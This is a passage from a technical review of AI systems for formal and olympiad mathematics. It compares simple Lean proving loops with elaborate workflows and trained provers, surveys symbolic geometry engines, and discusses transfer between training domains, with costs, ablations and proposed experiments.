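In the first row, h1's run cost about $726 in total ($1.08 for each of 672 problems), or $1.21 for each of its 598 proofs. Goedel-Architect's run cost $985.67, or $1.65 for each of its 597 proofs, so h1 was about 26% cheaper for practically the same score. At a lower score of about 508 problems, Goedel-Architect was slightly cheaper, at $294 compared with roughly $309 for h1.

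The 26% figure is uncertain. Goedel-Architect's more expensive run started from prose proofs and made up to four attempts per problem, and the cost table in *h1* indicates that it also used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model. The Meta team ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own computers and estimated the cost from a price list. It assumed that about 92% of the input was cached, meaning that the provider had already processed and stored it, and cached text costs a fiftieth of the normal price. Without caching, the same input would have cost about ten times as much. It is also unclear what prices or caching Goedel-Architect's figure is based on. It seems safest to conclude that the two systems cost about the same, which still counts against the more complicated one.

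Goedel-Architect compared its workflow with a simple baseline in which DeepSeek V4 Flash used Lean as a tool. The baseline solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample with 32 attempts per problem. Using the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full benchmark with one attempt per problem. Testing a new workflow against a weak baseline can easily make the workflow seem essential.

Numina-Lean-Agent used a special procedure only for A5, the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam. A coordinator divided the proof among subagents, with a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. In h1, GPT-5.2 alone solved all twelve problems, including A5 for $81.52, but it took 9,636 minutes in total, compared with 3,889 for Numina's full system. Running agents in parallel may therefore be worthwhile for the speed.

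#### The two exceptions

Among 707 problems, Moalla and colleagues found two that a workflow solved but h1 failed to solve with either the same model or the next one. One is Erdős problem 125, where Lean timed out in all sixteen of h1's attempts. The team blames the connection to Lean, so the result is little evidence of whether Gemini could have solved the problem. The Erdős row of the table excludes this problem. With it included, the full Nexus agent succeeds in 71.7% of attempts and h1 in 68.8%.

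The other is a theorem of William Burnside about groups of permutations. MerLean, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proved it in just over three hours by splitting it into 32 parts. With the same model, h1 failed eleven times, taking 255 hours and costing about $6,000 in total. This is the study's best example of a designed workflow finding a proof that persistent attempts without one did not. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team expects better models to keep closing such gaps. But the team tried the better model only in h1, and concedes that MerLean would probably have improved with it too.

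The rate of two exceptions in 707 problems is also misleadingly low, because 672 of the problems come from PutnamBench, and current systems solve nearly all of those. Both exceptions are among the other 35.

#### What makes the simple loop work

AxProverBase is also a simple loop, but it performed much worse than h1. It makes the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent its $20 on 287 versions of the proof, 175 of which failed because they loaded part of Mathlib incorrectly. In h1 all of Mathlib is already loaded, and the same model solved the problem with 20 small edits for $0.15.

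Moalla and colleagues removed or changed parts of h1 to see which mattered:

- Without any tools for searching the library, testing fragments or inspecting the proof, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Adding back a single search tool, or the one for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss.
- Without the notes between sessions, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 554 PutnamBench problems instead of 598.
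- With a new session after every turn, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of the 100 problems. With ten turns per session it solved 72, and with 200 it solved 60, apparently because very long sessions made it less effective.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems at $20.63 each with low reasoning effort, but 99 at $5.34 each with high effort, since it needed far fewer attempts to get a proof past Lean.

The comparison with Claude Code separates the effect of access to Lean from the effect of persistence. With Claude Opus 4.8, the ordinary version of Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems. It solved 73 when the team gave it h1's Lean tools and instructions, and h1 solved 83. Claude Code can stop before it has a valid proof, whereas h1 makes the model keep working after every rejected proof. People still designed important parts of the system, but most of those parts would help with any theorem. Such a design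 fits Sutton's argument for general methods better than a rule about how to split proofs would.

### The 2026 olympiad in Lean

At the 2026 IMO, several systems produced Lean proofs of all six problems. Axiom's AxiomProver took 1,496 minutes, summed across the problems, but the company did not report the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in a simple loop called h1, took as little as 160 minutes in total, at about $8 per problem. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all six in h1, at about $54 per problem. Humanfia, another simple loop, solved them with GPT-5.6 Sol for about $21 per problem.

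As in 2024, the systems started from formal statements, which Axiom had written. Even so, they were much faster than AlphaProof. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before the contest, so its training data can't have included the problems. The results show that a general model no longer needs a trained prover's help at this level. They can't show whether AxiomProver or h1 is better, because both got everything right.

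### Tests on which general models do modestly

General models look much weaker in other studies. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collects 321 problems from 13 areas of university mathematics, including topology and functional analysis, which contest benchmarks mostly omit. In Lean, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 10.6%, while Goedel-Prover-V2, a trained prover with 32 billion parameters, scored 21.9%.

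GPT-5.4 had the mathematical knowledge. It scored 64% on problems that the team had rewritten to ask for an answer instead of a proof, and 83% on multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea to use. Two earlier versions of Goedel-Prover scored about 5% and 20% on the same questions, though they proved about as many theorems in Lean as GPT-5.4. Hints in ordinary language helped two general models from DeepSeek but made the two Goedel-Provers perform worse. These results suggest that the provers learned patterns in Lean that don't depend much on being able to discuss mathematics.

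Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, tested models on 1,000 gaps that people had left in real Lean projects. Here the general models did better than at least one trained prover:

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Kimina Prover | 1.8% | 7.7% |

A fixed list of Lean's own automatic tactics solved 8.4% of the gaps, more than Kimina Prover, GPT-5.2 or Claude did in one attempt. Kimina Prover has only 8 billion parameters, and developers usually train provers on complete theorems, not on gaps in existing projects. An agent using Gemini Flash did best overall, but other approaches solved some gaps it missed. Trained provers could therefore still be useful in a mixed system, even where their own scores are low.

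### Whether Lean's feedback explains the difference

GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% when writing whole proofs without feedback from Lean. Yuan and colleagues note that the two highest-scoring provers in their main table worked interactively with Lean. So part of that table compares a trained prover that had feedback with a general model that had none.

In a cleaner test, a Google team (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026, *LEAP*) gave a general model and a trained prover the same 30 olympiad-style problems in Lean. In one setting, each model attempted 128 independent proofs per problem. In the other, it wrote one proof and could revise it up to 20 times using Lean's error messages.

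| Model | 128 attempts without feedback | One attempt with up to 20 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.0% | 6.6% |

Feedback nearly doubled Gemini's score, even though the model wrote far fewer proofs. It did not help the trained prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, which went from solving three problems to two. A plausible explanation is that revising a proof requires interpreting error messages, keeping track of earlier attempts and changing the plan, and that training on finished proofs teaches little of this. But Goedel-Prover-V2 is a small model, and other provers, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, learn to use feedback during training.

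On the 2025 Putnam, Gemini 3.1 Pro without feedback solved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each. The same model solved all twelve in LEAP, Kung and colleagues' workflow, and all twelve in h1. Hilbert, a workflow that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2, solved four, and Aristotle solved nine. LEAP uses no trained prover. It keeps a shared record of lemmas, so a result proved for one plan can be used in the others. It also proved all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved.

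Kung and colleagues also tested LEAP without the language model that reviews each plan, one of the more elaborate parts of their workflow. This version failed on problem A5 in all eight tries. In a typical failure, it kept "splitting" a theorem into a lemma that was identical to the theorem. Yet h1 solved A5 with the same Gemini model and no such reviewer, so the reviewer may mainly fix a problem that LEAP creates by making the model split theorems.

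Feedback explains a lot, but not everything. The smaller Gemini models in the Nexus experiment had the same feedback as Gemini 3.1 Pro and still solved none of the nine Erdős problems. In *MathAdv*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can use Lean and search its library, solved 21 problems that plain GPT-5.4 had missed. Even if it also solved every problem that GPT-5.4 had, its score would be about 17%, below Goedel-Prover-V2's. None of the systems solved any of the topology problems. Yuan and colleagues found that feedback worked well for fixing small errors but not reliably for fixing a proof with a bad plan, and most of the agents' successful proofs were short.

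The amount of feedback probably also matters. The controlled feedback test in *MathAdv* allowed at most three turns, while one successful h1 run took 1,123 rounds of notes. GPT-5.4 is also older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody seems to have run a current model in h1 on the MathAdv problems, which would show fairly cheaply whether areas such as topology are still a weakness.

### What could be distorting these comparisons

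The largest uncertainty is what the general models learned in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data, so any of these models may have learned from an earlier prover's Lean proofs. This matters most for Gemini, since Google also built AlphaProof.

Models may also have been trained on the test problems. PutnamBench uses old contest problems whose solutions have been public for years, so a model might reproduce the idea of a proof even if its training data contained no Lean version. The 2026 olympiad avoids this, and for the 2025 Putnam the Meta team used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 partly because both models predate the problems or their solutions. Opus 4.5 solved only seven of the twelve problems, for $1,429 in total, while GPT-5.2 solved all twelve for $565. On new problems, the choice of general model can make as much difference as the choice between a loop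 and a workflow.

The comparison also mixes the effects of size and specialisation. Kimina Prover has 8 billion parameters and Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion, whereas the leading general models are probably far larger. A large trained prover might beat all of them, but a company that could afford to build one would probably rather sell a general model.

Most of these results come from a single run. When Moalla and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench, it solved 7, 8, 6 and 6 theorems, so MerLean's lead of one theorem over h1 could easily be luck. A workflow's performance can also depend heavily on the model it uses. In tests by Kung and colleagues, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 76.7% of the easier olympiad-style problems with its usual Claude model, but only 43.3% when they adapted it to run on Gemini alone.

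### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would keep the trained weights and the workflow separate:

1. Start from one general model with documented training data, and make two copies. Train one further on Lean proofs. Train the other for the same amount of computing on other tasks, with no Lean.
2. Run both copies in a simple loop like h1 and in a workflow like LEAP or MerLean, which gives four combinations.
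3. Use problems that people wrote after the training data ends, including contest problems, topology and gaps in real Lean projects.
4. Give every combination the same amount of computing per problem, count the failed attempts, repeat each run several times, and report the share solved at every budget.

If the copy trained on Lean was ahead only at small budgets, provers would be a way to save money on easy theorems. If it stayed ahead as the budget grew, there would still be a good reason for general models to call one. If the workflow kept its lead with both copies, built-in mathematical strategy would still be useful regardless of the weights. The researchers should repeat the test at several model sizes, because training on Lean may help a small model a lot and a large one hardly at all.

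Mistral AI could run a rough version now by putting Leanstral 1.5 and the general Mistral Small 4 into h1 with the same budget. The two models may differ in more than their Lean training, but they are much more closely related than any pair in the published comparisons.

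## Geometry: symbolic engines against general models

The 2026 olympiad problems that GPT-5.6 Sol proved in Lean included Problem 2, a plane geometry problem. A year earlier, ByteDance was still building a separate system for geometry, as Google DeepMind had before it.

### Why geometry had its own systems

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) said that Lean did not support geometry well enough, but gave no figures. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested seven general models on translating 200 geometry problems directly into Lean, with one attempt at each. Only 37% of the statements compiled, and even for GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 55%.

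Part of the trouble is that geometry problems leave a lot for the diagram to clarify. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the line through B and C, on the segment BC, or on the segment but not at either endpoint. A student picks the right meaning from the figure, but in Lean these are three different statements.

A specialised system avoids much of this. The original AlphaGeometry, from 2024, described figures with only nine relations, such as equal lengths, parallel lines and four points on one circle. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, these could state 66% of the geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. Such systems also keep a numerical drawing of the figure, so they can look up which side of a line a point is on instead of proving it.

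### AlphaGeometry's loop

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies a fixed list of rules. It adds each new fact to those it already has and continues until the rules produce nothing new. The result is the deductive closure, the set of all facts the rules can derive from that figure.

The engine also does algebra with angles and lengths. It gives each line a direction, d, and treats two lines as parallel if their directions differ by 0° or 180°. If line a is perpendicular to b, and b is perpendicular to c, then d(a) − d(b) = 90° and d(b) − d(c) = 90°. Adding the equations gives d(a) − d(c) = 180°, so a and c are parallel. The engine solves many such equations at once by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations.

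Many olympiad proofs also need an auxiliary point, which is a point the problem doesn't mention. The engine can't add one, so a language model suggests it. A simple example is proving that if AB = AC in a triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. In AlphaGeometry's language the goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

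Suppose that the engine has only one rule about triangles: if two different triangles have equal sides, their angles are equal too. (A real engine has more rules and might not need any help here.) The loop would go like this:

1. The engine knows that AB = AC. The figure contains only one triangle, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the engine stops.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
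3. The engine resumes. BD = CD because D is the midpoint, AB = AC by assumption, and AD is a side of both triangles ABD and ACD. The two triangles therefore have equal sides, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

On harder problems, the system explores many suggestions and may add several points before the engine finds a proof. It can succeed even when most of the language model's suggestions are useless, because a useless point wastes computing time but doesn't make the proof wrong.

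### How to make training problems

Olympiads have produced far too few geometry problems to train a language model, so Google DeepMind generated them:

1. A program draws a random figure.
2. The engine derives everything it can about the figure.
3. For each derived fact, the program works backwards to find the premises and points that the proof used.
4. If the proof used a point that the statement of the problem doesn't need, the program marks it as auxiliary.

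A random figure might contain an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of BC, from which the engine would deduce that the base angles are equal. That claim concerns only A, B and C, but the proof uses D, so the example trains the language model to suggest the midpoint.

The program also has to remove points that neither the statement nor the proof needs. The original AlphaGeometry tried removing subsets of points, which soon becomes impractical, since 20 points have about a million subsets. AlphaGeometry 2 goes through the points one at a time and drops each one that the engine can do without. Its training proofs are also a better mix, with about half containing an auxiliary point, compared with 9% before. Because the figures are random, the team could avoid starting from human-written problems, which reduces the risk of training on test problems.

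### What AlphaGeometry 2 added

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. It solved 42 (84%), while its predecessor solved 27 (54%). The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

Much of the improvement probably came from being able to state more problems. The team added relations for moving points, for linear equations between angles or lengths, and for questions such as "find the angle". This increased the number of problems the system could attempt from 33 to 44. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 33, or 82%. At the same rate, it would have solved 36 of the 44, so these additions might account for about nine of the 15 extra solutions, if the added problems were no harder than the old ones.

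The engine also became more than 300 times faster, cutting its running time on 25 hard problems from almost 20 minutes to about 3.4 seconds. It can also now handle two points that have different names but are in the same place. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X is on a certain circle. The language model can suggest a new point, Y, where line a meets the circle. If the engine then proves that Y is also on b, Y must be X, so X is on the circle. This can be much easier than a direct proof because the rules about angles in a circle apply to Y from the start.

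Finally, the language model and the engine share more information. Before suggesting a point, the model receives the facts the engine has proved, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and those that appear true in the numerical drawing. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

### Whether the language model needs a special format

AlphaGeometry 2's language model normally reads a compact geometry notation. It uses its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. If these mattered a lot, a general model would be at a disadvantage, but Chervonyi and colleagues found that they made no difference to the number of IMO problems solved:

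- A general tokeniser with a vocabulary of 300,000 tokens did as well as custom ones with a few thousand.
- A model trained on the same data translated into English did as well as one trained on the geometry notation.
- As an earlier section described, a model that had first learned general mathematics did no better or worse than one trained from scratch.

Giving the model the diagram didn't help on its own either. The team suspects that olympiad diagrams are too crowded, and the text already contained much of the information.

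The English version, however, was a stilted, word-for-word rendering of the notation, with lines such as "construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear". The experiment shows that a language model can suggest useful points without special symbols, but leaves open whether it could cope with problems as people write them. The engine still needed formal input.

Another result suggests that the language model needs less training than the huge dataset implies. After training on only about 200 million tokens, one model with the new engine solved 27 of the 50 problems, as many as the whole original system. The new engine alone solved 16.

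### Other ways to choose the points

Later systems kept an engine of this kind but changed how they choose the points. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry follows AlphaGeometry fairly closely. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, a language model that reasons in prose and calls an engine. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes HAGeo, which has no neural network.

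| System | What chooses the points | Geometry training data | IMO problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Language model trained only on geometry | 100 million problems | 27 of 50 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several language models | 300 million problems | 42 of 50 |
| Seed-Geometry | Language model pretrained on code and mathematics | 230 million problems | 43 of 50 |
| InternGeometry | Reasoning model with 32 billion parameters | 13,000 examples | 44 of 50 |
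| HAGeo | Simple rules and random choice | None | 28 of 30 |

HAGeo's score is for an easier set of 30 problems that the original AlphaGeometry could express. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30.

#### Seed-Geometry

Seed-Geometry's model started from ByteDance's general Seed family, so it is closer to a fine-tuned general model than AlphaGeometry's was. It suggests points without being given the statement to be proved, which the team found made training and solving more manageable. Apparently, many useful points can be found just by recognising a promising figure.

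#### InternGeometry

InternGeometry gives more of the work to the language model. At each step the model writes out its reasoning in prose, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim for the engine to prove. It can do this up to 200 times in one attempt, with a summary of earlier steps to keep its input short. When Zhao and colleagues stopped it from proposing claims, it solved only 35 of the 50 problems. Without the summaries it solved 20.

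The team trained it by reinforcement learning on generated problems, adjusting their difficulty to the model's progress. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the average learning signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The software therefore made the problems harder when the model solved more than half of them and easier when it solved fewer. When trained on the same problems in no particular order, the final model solved 38 instead of 44.

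InternGeometry's 13,000 training examples are about 0.004% of the number AlphaGeometry 2 used, but the gap is smaller when measured in tokens. InternGeometry trained on about 1.9 billion tokens of geometry and AlphaGeometry 2 on up to a trillion, a ratio of about 0.2%. Neither percentage includes what InternGeometry's base model had already learned. InternGeometry also takes a lot of compute to run. A problem that takes all 256 permitted attempts uses about 23 million tokens, at the average length that Zhao and colleagues report.

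The six problems that InternGeometry failed to solve are the same six that AlphaGeometry 2 could not express. The language model therefore solved every problem the specialist system could attempt, but it was still limited by the engine it depended on.

#### HAGeo

HAGeo replaces the language model with a search for points that have a special property, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It finds these by calculating coordinates for the figure, then picks some at random, along with a few arbitrary points, and runs the engine again. On the 30-problem set, it made up to 4,096 attempts per problem.

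Even choosing the points completely at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, about the same as the original AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues also tested the methods on a new set of 409 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 43% of them. With up to 2,048 attempts, random points solved 50% and HAGeo solved 64%. With 8,192 attempts HAGeo reached 70%, but it solved only two of the 22 hardest problems.

This isn't a clean test of whether a neural network is useful, because HAGeo and the random method both used an engine that is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and allows two names for the same point. Comparing HAGeo with random points on this shared engine is fairer, and it shows that choosing points well helps. Still, the results suggest that the original AlphaGeometry owed more to its engine, and less to its language model's creativity, than people usually assume.

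### Geometry proved in Lean

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof for the first problem of 2020. One step relied on three points being on the same line, which the proof had not established. They therefore count AlphaGeometry as having solved 24 of the 30 problems instead of 25. A symbolic engine can be wrong if its rules or code are wrong, so its proofs are less trustworthy than those checked by Lean's kernel.

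MechGeo combines general models with Lean and ordinary computer algebra programs. The model first writes each problem in a small geometry language, and a program then translates that into Lean. The special format helps a lot here. With no rounds of correction, GPT-5.6 Sol's statements compiled 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% when it wrote Lean directly. With the format, the model doesn't have to know the details of Mathlib, a difficulty that never arose in AlphaGeometry's experiments.

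To prove a theorem, the model plans the argument and splits it into smaller claims. It can prove some of them with existing theorems in Mathlib and turn others into algebra. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). Then AB = AC means that

(x + 1)² + y² − (x − 1)² − y² = 4x = 0.

The tangents of the base angles are y/(1 + x) and y/(1 − x). For these to be equal, it is enough that

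y(1 − x) − y(1 + x) = −2xy = 0.

Since −2xy = (−y/2) × 4x, the second equation follows from the first. Real problems have many equations, and finding the right multipliers (here −y/2) can be very hard. A computer algebra program finds them, and Lean then only has to multiply out and check. Bugs in the program would not endanger the proof, since a wrong multiplier would fail the check.

Wu's method, from the 1970s, solves geometry by algebra, turning a whole problem into polynomials. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined it with AlphaGeometry and solved 27 of the 30 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry's published score. MechGeo has the advantage that the language model can break up the algebra first. For the first problem of 2008, it replaced 16 equations in 22 variables with several small systems, each with at most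 ten variables.

#### MechGeo's results

Shen and colleagues report Lean proofs of 43 past IMO problems and of Problem 2 from 2026. For 29 of the 43, the system proved the statement it had written itself. It found counterexamples to its other 14 statements and proved all 14 after experts corrected them, so the result is not fully automatic. The 43 problems are also a different set from AlphaGeometry 2's 50.

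The counterexamples show how easy it is to get a geometry statement wrong. The formal version of a 2007 problem about a parallelogram ABCD allowed all four corners to lie on one line, with B and C in the same place, and the theorem is false for that figure. Three experts had judged 157 of the system's 200 translations faithful to the original problems, but the system disproved 22 of those 157.

To measure how much the tools contribute, the team ran the system with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 200 problems and 31 others from PutnamBench:

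| Version | Problems proved, out of 231 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with all tools | 73 |
| Without the computer algebra programs | 29 |
| Also without the library that turns geometry into algebra | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all tools | 175 |

The algebra tools more than doubled DeepSeek's score. But replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar effect, and the team did not test Sol without the tools. Sol may be good enough at algebra and Lean to need little help from them. That would fit its result in h1, the simple loop from the previous section, where it solved Problem 2 of 2026 without a geometry engine.

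### Geometry in prose

In early 2025, general models seemed far from solving olympiad geometry in ordinary language. Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 IMO problems. When their own language models tried to write whole proofs without the engine, most of the steps were valid, but the models could not complete a proof.

A few months later, the medal-winning models from Google and OpenAI both solved the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO in prose. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how their methods differed. OpenAI's model put the figure in coordinates and worked through the equations, while Google's mostly used abstract arguments, including several about cyclic quadrilaterals, whose four corners lie on one circle. The two models' solutions to the other problems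 were much alike.

Epoch AI found a similar difference in the public version of Deep Think, which relied less on coordinates than other models did. In one problem from a 2025 American contest, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated 60° anticlockwise about the origin, and the task is to find where the original and rotated curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Other models wrote down the equation of the rotated parabola and got an equation with an x⁴ term. Deep Think used the fact that a rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the origin, which made the calculation much simpler. A person might notice that the rotated parabola is also a mirror image of the original, so the two meet where the original crosses the mirror line y = −√3x, which gives the quadratic equation x² + √3x − 4 = 0.

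This evidence comes from a handful of problems in a study that Google commissioned, though Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI suggests that Google may have trained Deep Think on data from AlphaGeometry, which, like Deep Think, uses concepts such as cyclic quadrilaterals instead of coordinates. Google has not confirmed this. But a Google DeepMind executive has said that AlphaProof generated training data for Deep Think, so at least one of the 2024 specialists helped train the general model that followed it. If AlphaGeometry did too, some of its skill passed to Deep Think through training data, as the third view predicts.

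OpenAI's coordinate proof shows that a model can solve a hard geometry problem without AlphaGeometry's skill at finding clever extra points. Many human contestants also solve hard problems by calculation. These proofs can be long and dull, but they earn the same marks.

### What the engines still do

General models have clearly taken over one part of the work, choosing constructions. InternGeometry chose points at least as well as AlphaGeometry 2, although it had some geometry training. Google's olympiad model found a mostly conceptual proof without an engine. HAGeo shows that a fast program can also do much of this job, so the need to choose constructions was perhaps never as strong a reason to build a specialised neural network as it seemed.

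Symbolic engines still do most exhaustive deduction. A language model can prove the facts it needs, but having it list every equal angle in a figure would be wasteful. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each on ordinary processors, and Seed-Geometry solved the 2025 problem in two seconds. These times don't include translating the problem into a form the engine can use, which can be the harder part. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older general model, to translate problems for HAGeo, fewer than 20% of the translations passed their numerical check without manual work. A fast engine therefore still needs a person or a good general model to translate problems for it.

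The published scores can't show how much a current general model gains from a symbolic engine. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting geometry solvers separately from systems that use general proof languages, but this leaves out the most important comparison here, which is to give one current model the same new problems in prose, in Lean alone, in Lean with computer algebra, and with a symbolic engine it can call. Researchers would also need to count the resources used for translation and failed attempts, and have people mark the prose proofs.

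Running MechGeo with GPT-5.6 Sol but without its algebra tools would answer part of the question. If Sol still proved nearly everything, the engines would mainly save time and money. A large drop in the number of proofs would mean that even one of the strongest general models depends on a specialised program for geometry, at least when it has to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

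## Whether training in one domain improves another

In Google DeepMind's geometry experiments, training a model on general mathematics first did not help it solve more olympiad problems. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck and Harmonic's founders nevertheless expect skill in mathematics to carry over to other sciences. Researchers can directly test how far training in one domain improves another, and all three views of where AI is heading depend on the answer.

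### How to measure transfer

Training in one domain can raise performance in another, which is called positive transfer, or lower it, which is called negative transfer. Forgetting is negative transfer in which a model loses an ability it already had. Negative transfer can also occur without forgetting, for example if early training on one subject makes a model worse at learning the next. Severe forgetting in neural networks is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen identified it in 1989, according to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025).

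Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a simple index of how well gains in mathematics carry over. For each test, they calculate the relative gain:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

They average these gains over the tests in each domain and then compare the averages:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other domain) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

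Suppose training on mathematics raises a model's maths score from 40% to 50% and its coding score from 20% to 22%. The relative gains are 25% and 10%. The coding gain is 40% of the maths gain, so the index is 40. If the coding score had fallen to 18% instead, the index would be −40. The index can mislead when a starting score or the maths gain is very small, because the calculation divides by these numbers.

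### Why success in Lean does not show transfer

GPT-5.6 Sol proves hard theorems in Lean and also does many other kinds of work. Its skill in Lean may come from general reasoning, but it may also come from extensive training on Lean itself, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Mathlib is public, so some of it is probably in the training data of almost any model trained on code from the web.

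Direct practice can make a large difference. Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, studied how well a model writes Lean inside real research projects. Training on Lean from such projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%, and the share of statements that fully agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%. A laboratory that trained a general model this way would improve the model's Lean scores without any transfer from other subjects.

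Jiang and colleagues warn that better scores in prose mathematics do not by themselves demonstrate ability in formal proof. A new model may outperform its predecessor at both simply because it had more training in both, better tools or more computing power.

### From prose to Lean

Prose mathematics can help a model write Lean proofs in two ways. The model can train on it beforehand, or it can read a prose proof while it works, which leaves its weights unchanged. Most experiments give the model a proof to read, so they don't measure transfer, which happens only through training.

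*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a ByteDance prover that works from a Lean outline of a prose proof. If the prover can neither prove nor disprove a lemma in the outline, the system writes a new prose proof of that lemma and splits it into further lemmas. Some skill in prose also influenced the weights of the model that writes the Lean outlines, through the reward used in its reinforcement learning. An outline earned a reward of 1 if it contained at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check, got a quality rating of at least 0.7 from a language model, and had no lemma that ByteDance's prose prover found to be false. All other outlines earned −1. The prose prover checked the lemmas because this took less computation than disproving them in Lean.

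The published scores don't show how much the prose proofs contributed. On its own, ByteDance's trained prover solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and the full workflow solved 580. But besides using prose proofs, the workflow splits problems, searches for much longer and uses more computing power. A proper test would remove only the prose proofs and keep the splitting and the budget the same.

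*Scaling Natural-Language Graph-Based Test Time Compute for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) reports smaller gains from a simpler change, giving two older Lean provers prose notes on related proofs. On miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems in Lean, one prover's score rose from 32.4% to 36.9% and the other's from 35.8% to 37.7%.

A proof written for human readers often has to be rewritten before it can be translated into a formal one. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes replacing words such as "obviously" and "similarly" with explicit steps, and regenerating proofs that lack rigour altogether. For some number-theory problems, the model is instructed to ignore the prose proof. To show that no whole number below 100 has a square ending in 7, for example, a person would argue from the possible last digits, but in Lean it is easier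 to check all 100 cases.

*CriticLean* (2025) comes closer to testing transfer through training. It describes models that judge whether a Lean statement matches the original problem. At every size tested, models trained on a mixture of these judgements and reasoning in mathematics and code did better than models trained only on the judgements. The mixture had three examples of other reasoning for each judgement. This looks like positive transfer, though some of the improvement may come from more training.

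### From Lean to other work

There are few controlled studies in the opposite direction. The most useful one concerns Goedel-Prover-V2, the trained prover that Lean's error messages had not helped in Kung and colleagues' experiment. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then trained it with reinforcement learning in Lean.

In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affected tool calls unrelated to mathematics, such as requests to weather services, databases and file systems. They then trained the fine-tuned model on 100 more examples, in which a model searches Mathlib for useful theorems before writing a proof.

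| Model | Correct tool calls | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| After fine-tuning on formal mathematics | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| After reinforcement learning in Lean as well | 18.1% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuned version plus 100 search examples | 83.8% | 21.7% |

The fine-tuned prover scored well on cases that needed no tool call only because it hardly ever called a tool. The 100 examples restored most of the lost ability, even though they involved a single tool and a different format from the test. Chung and colleagues conclude that training in Lean had suppressed the ability without erasing it. That seems right, because 100 examples would be very few to teach general tool use from scratch, and 18,000 examples did no better. But the model now called a tool in most cases where it shouldn't have, probably because every training example included a search.

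The ability to search also helped with Lean itself. On ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems, the number solved within 32 attempts rose from 40 to 48 out of 186. In 36 of those 48 proofs, the model used at least one theorem that it never wrote when it had no search tool. But on miniF2F, the score fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.0%.

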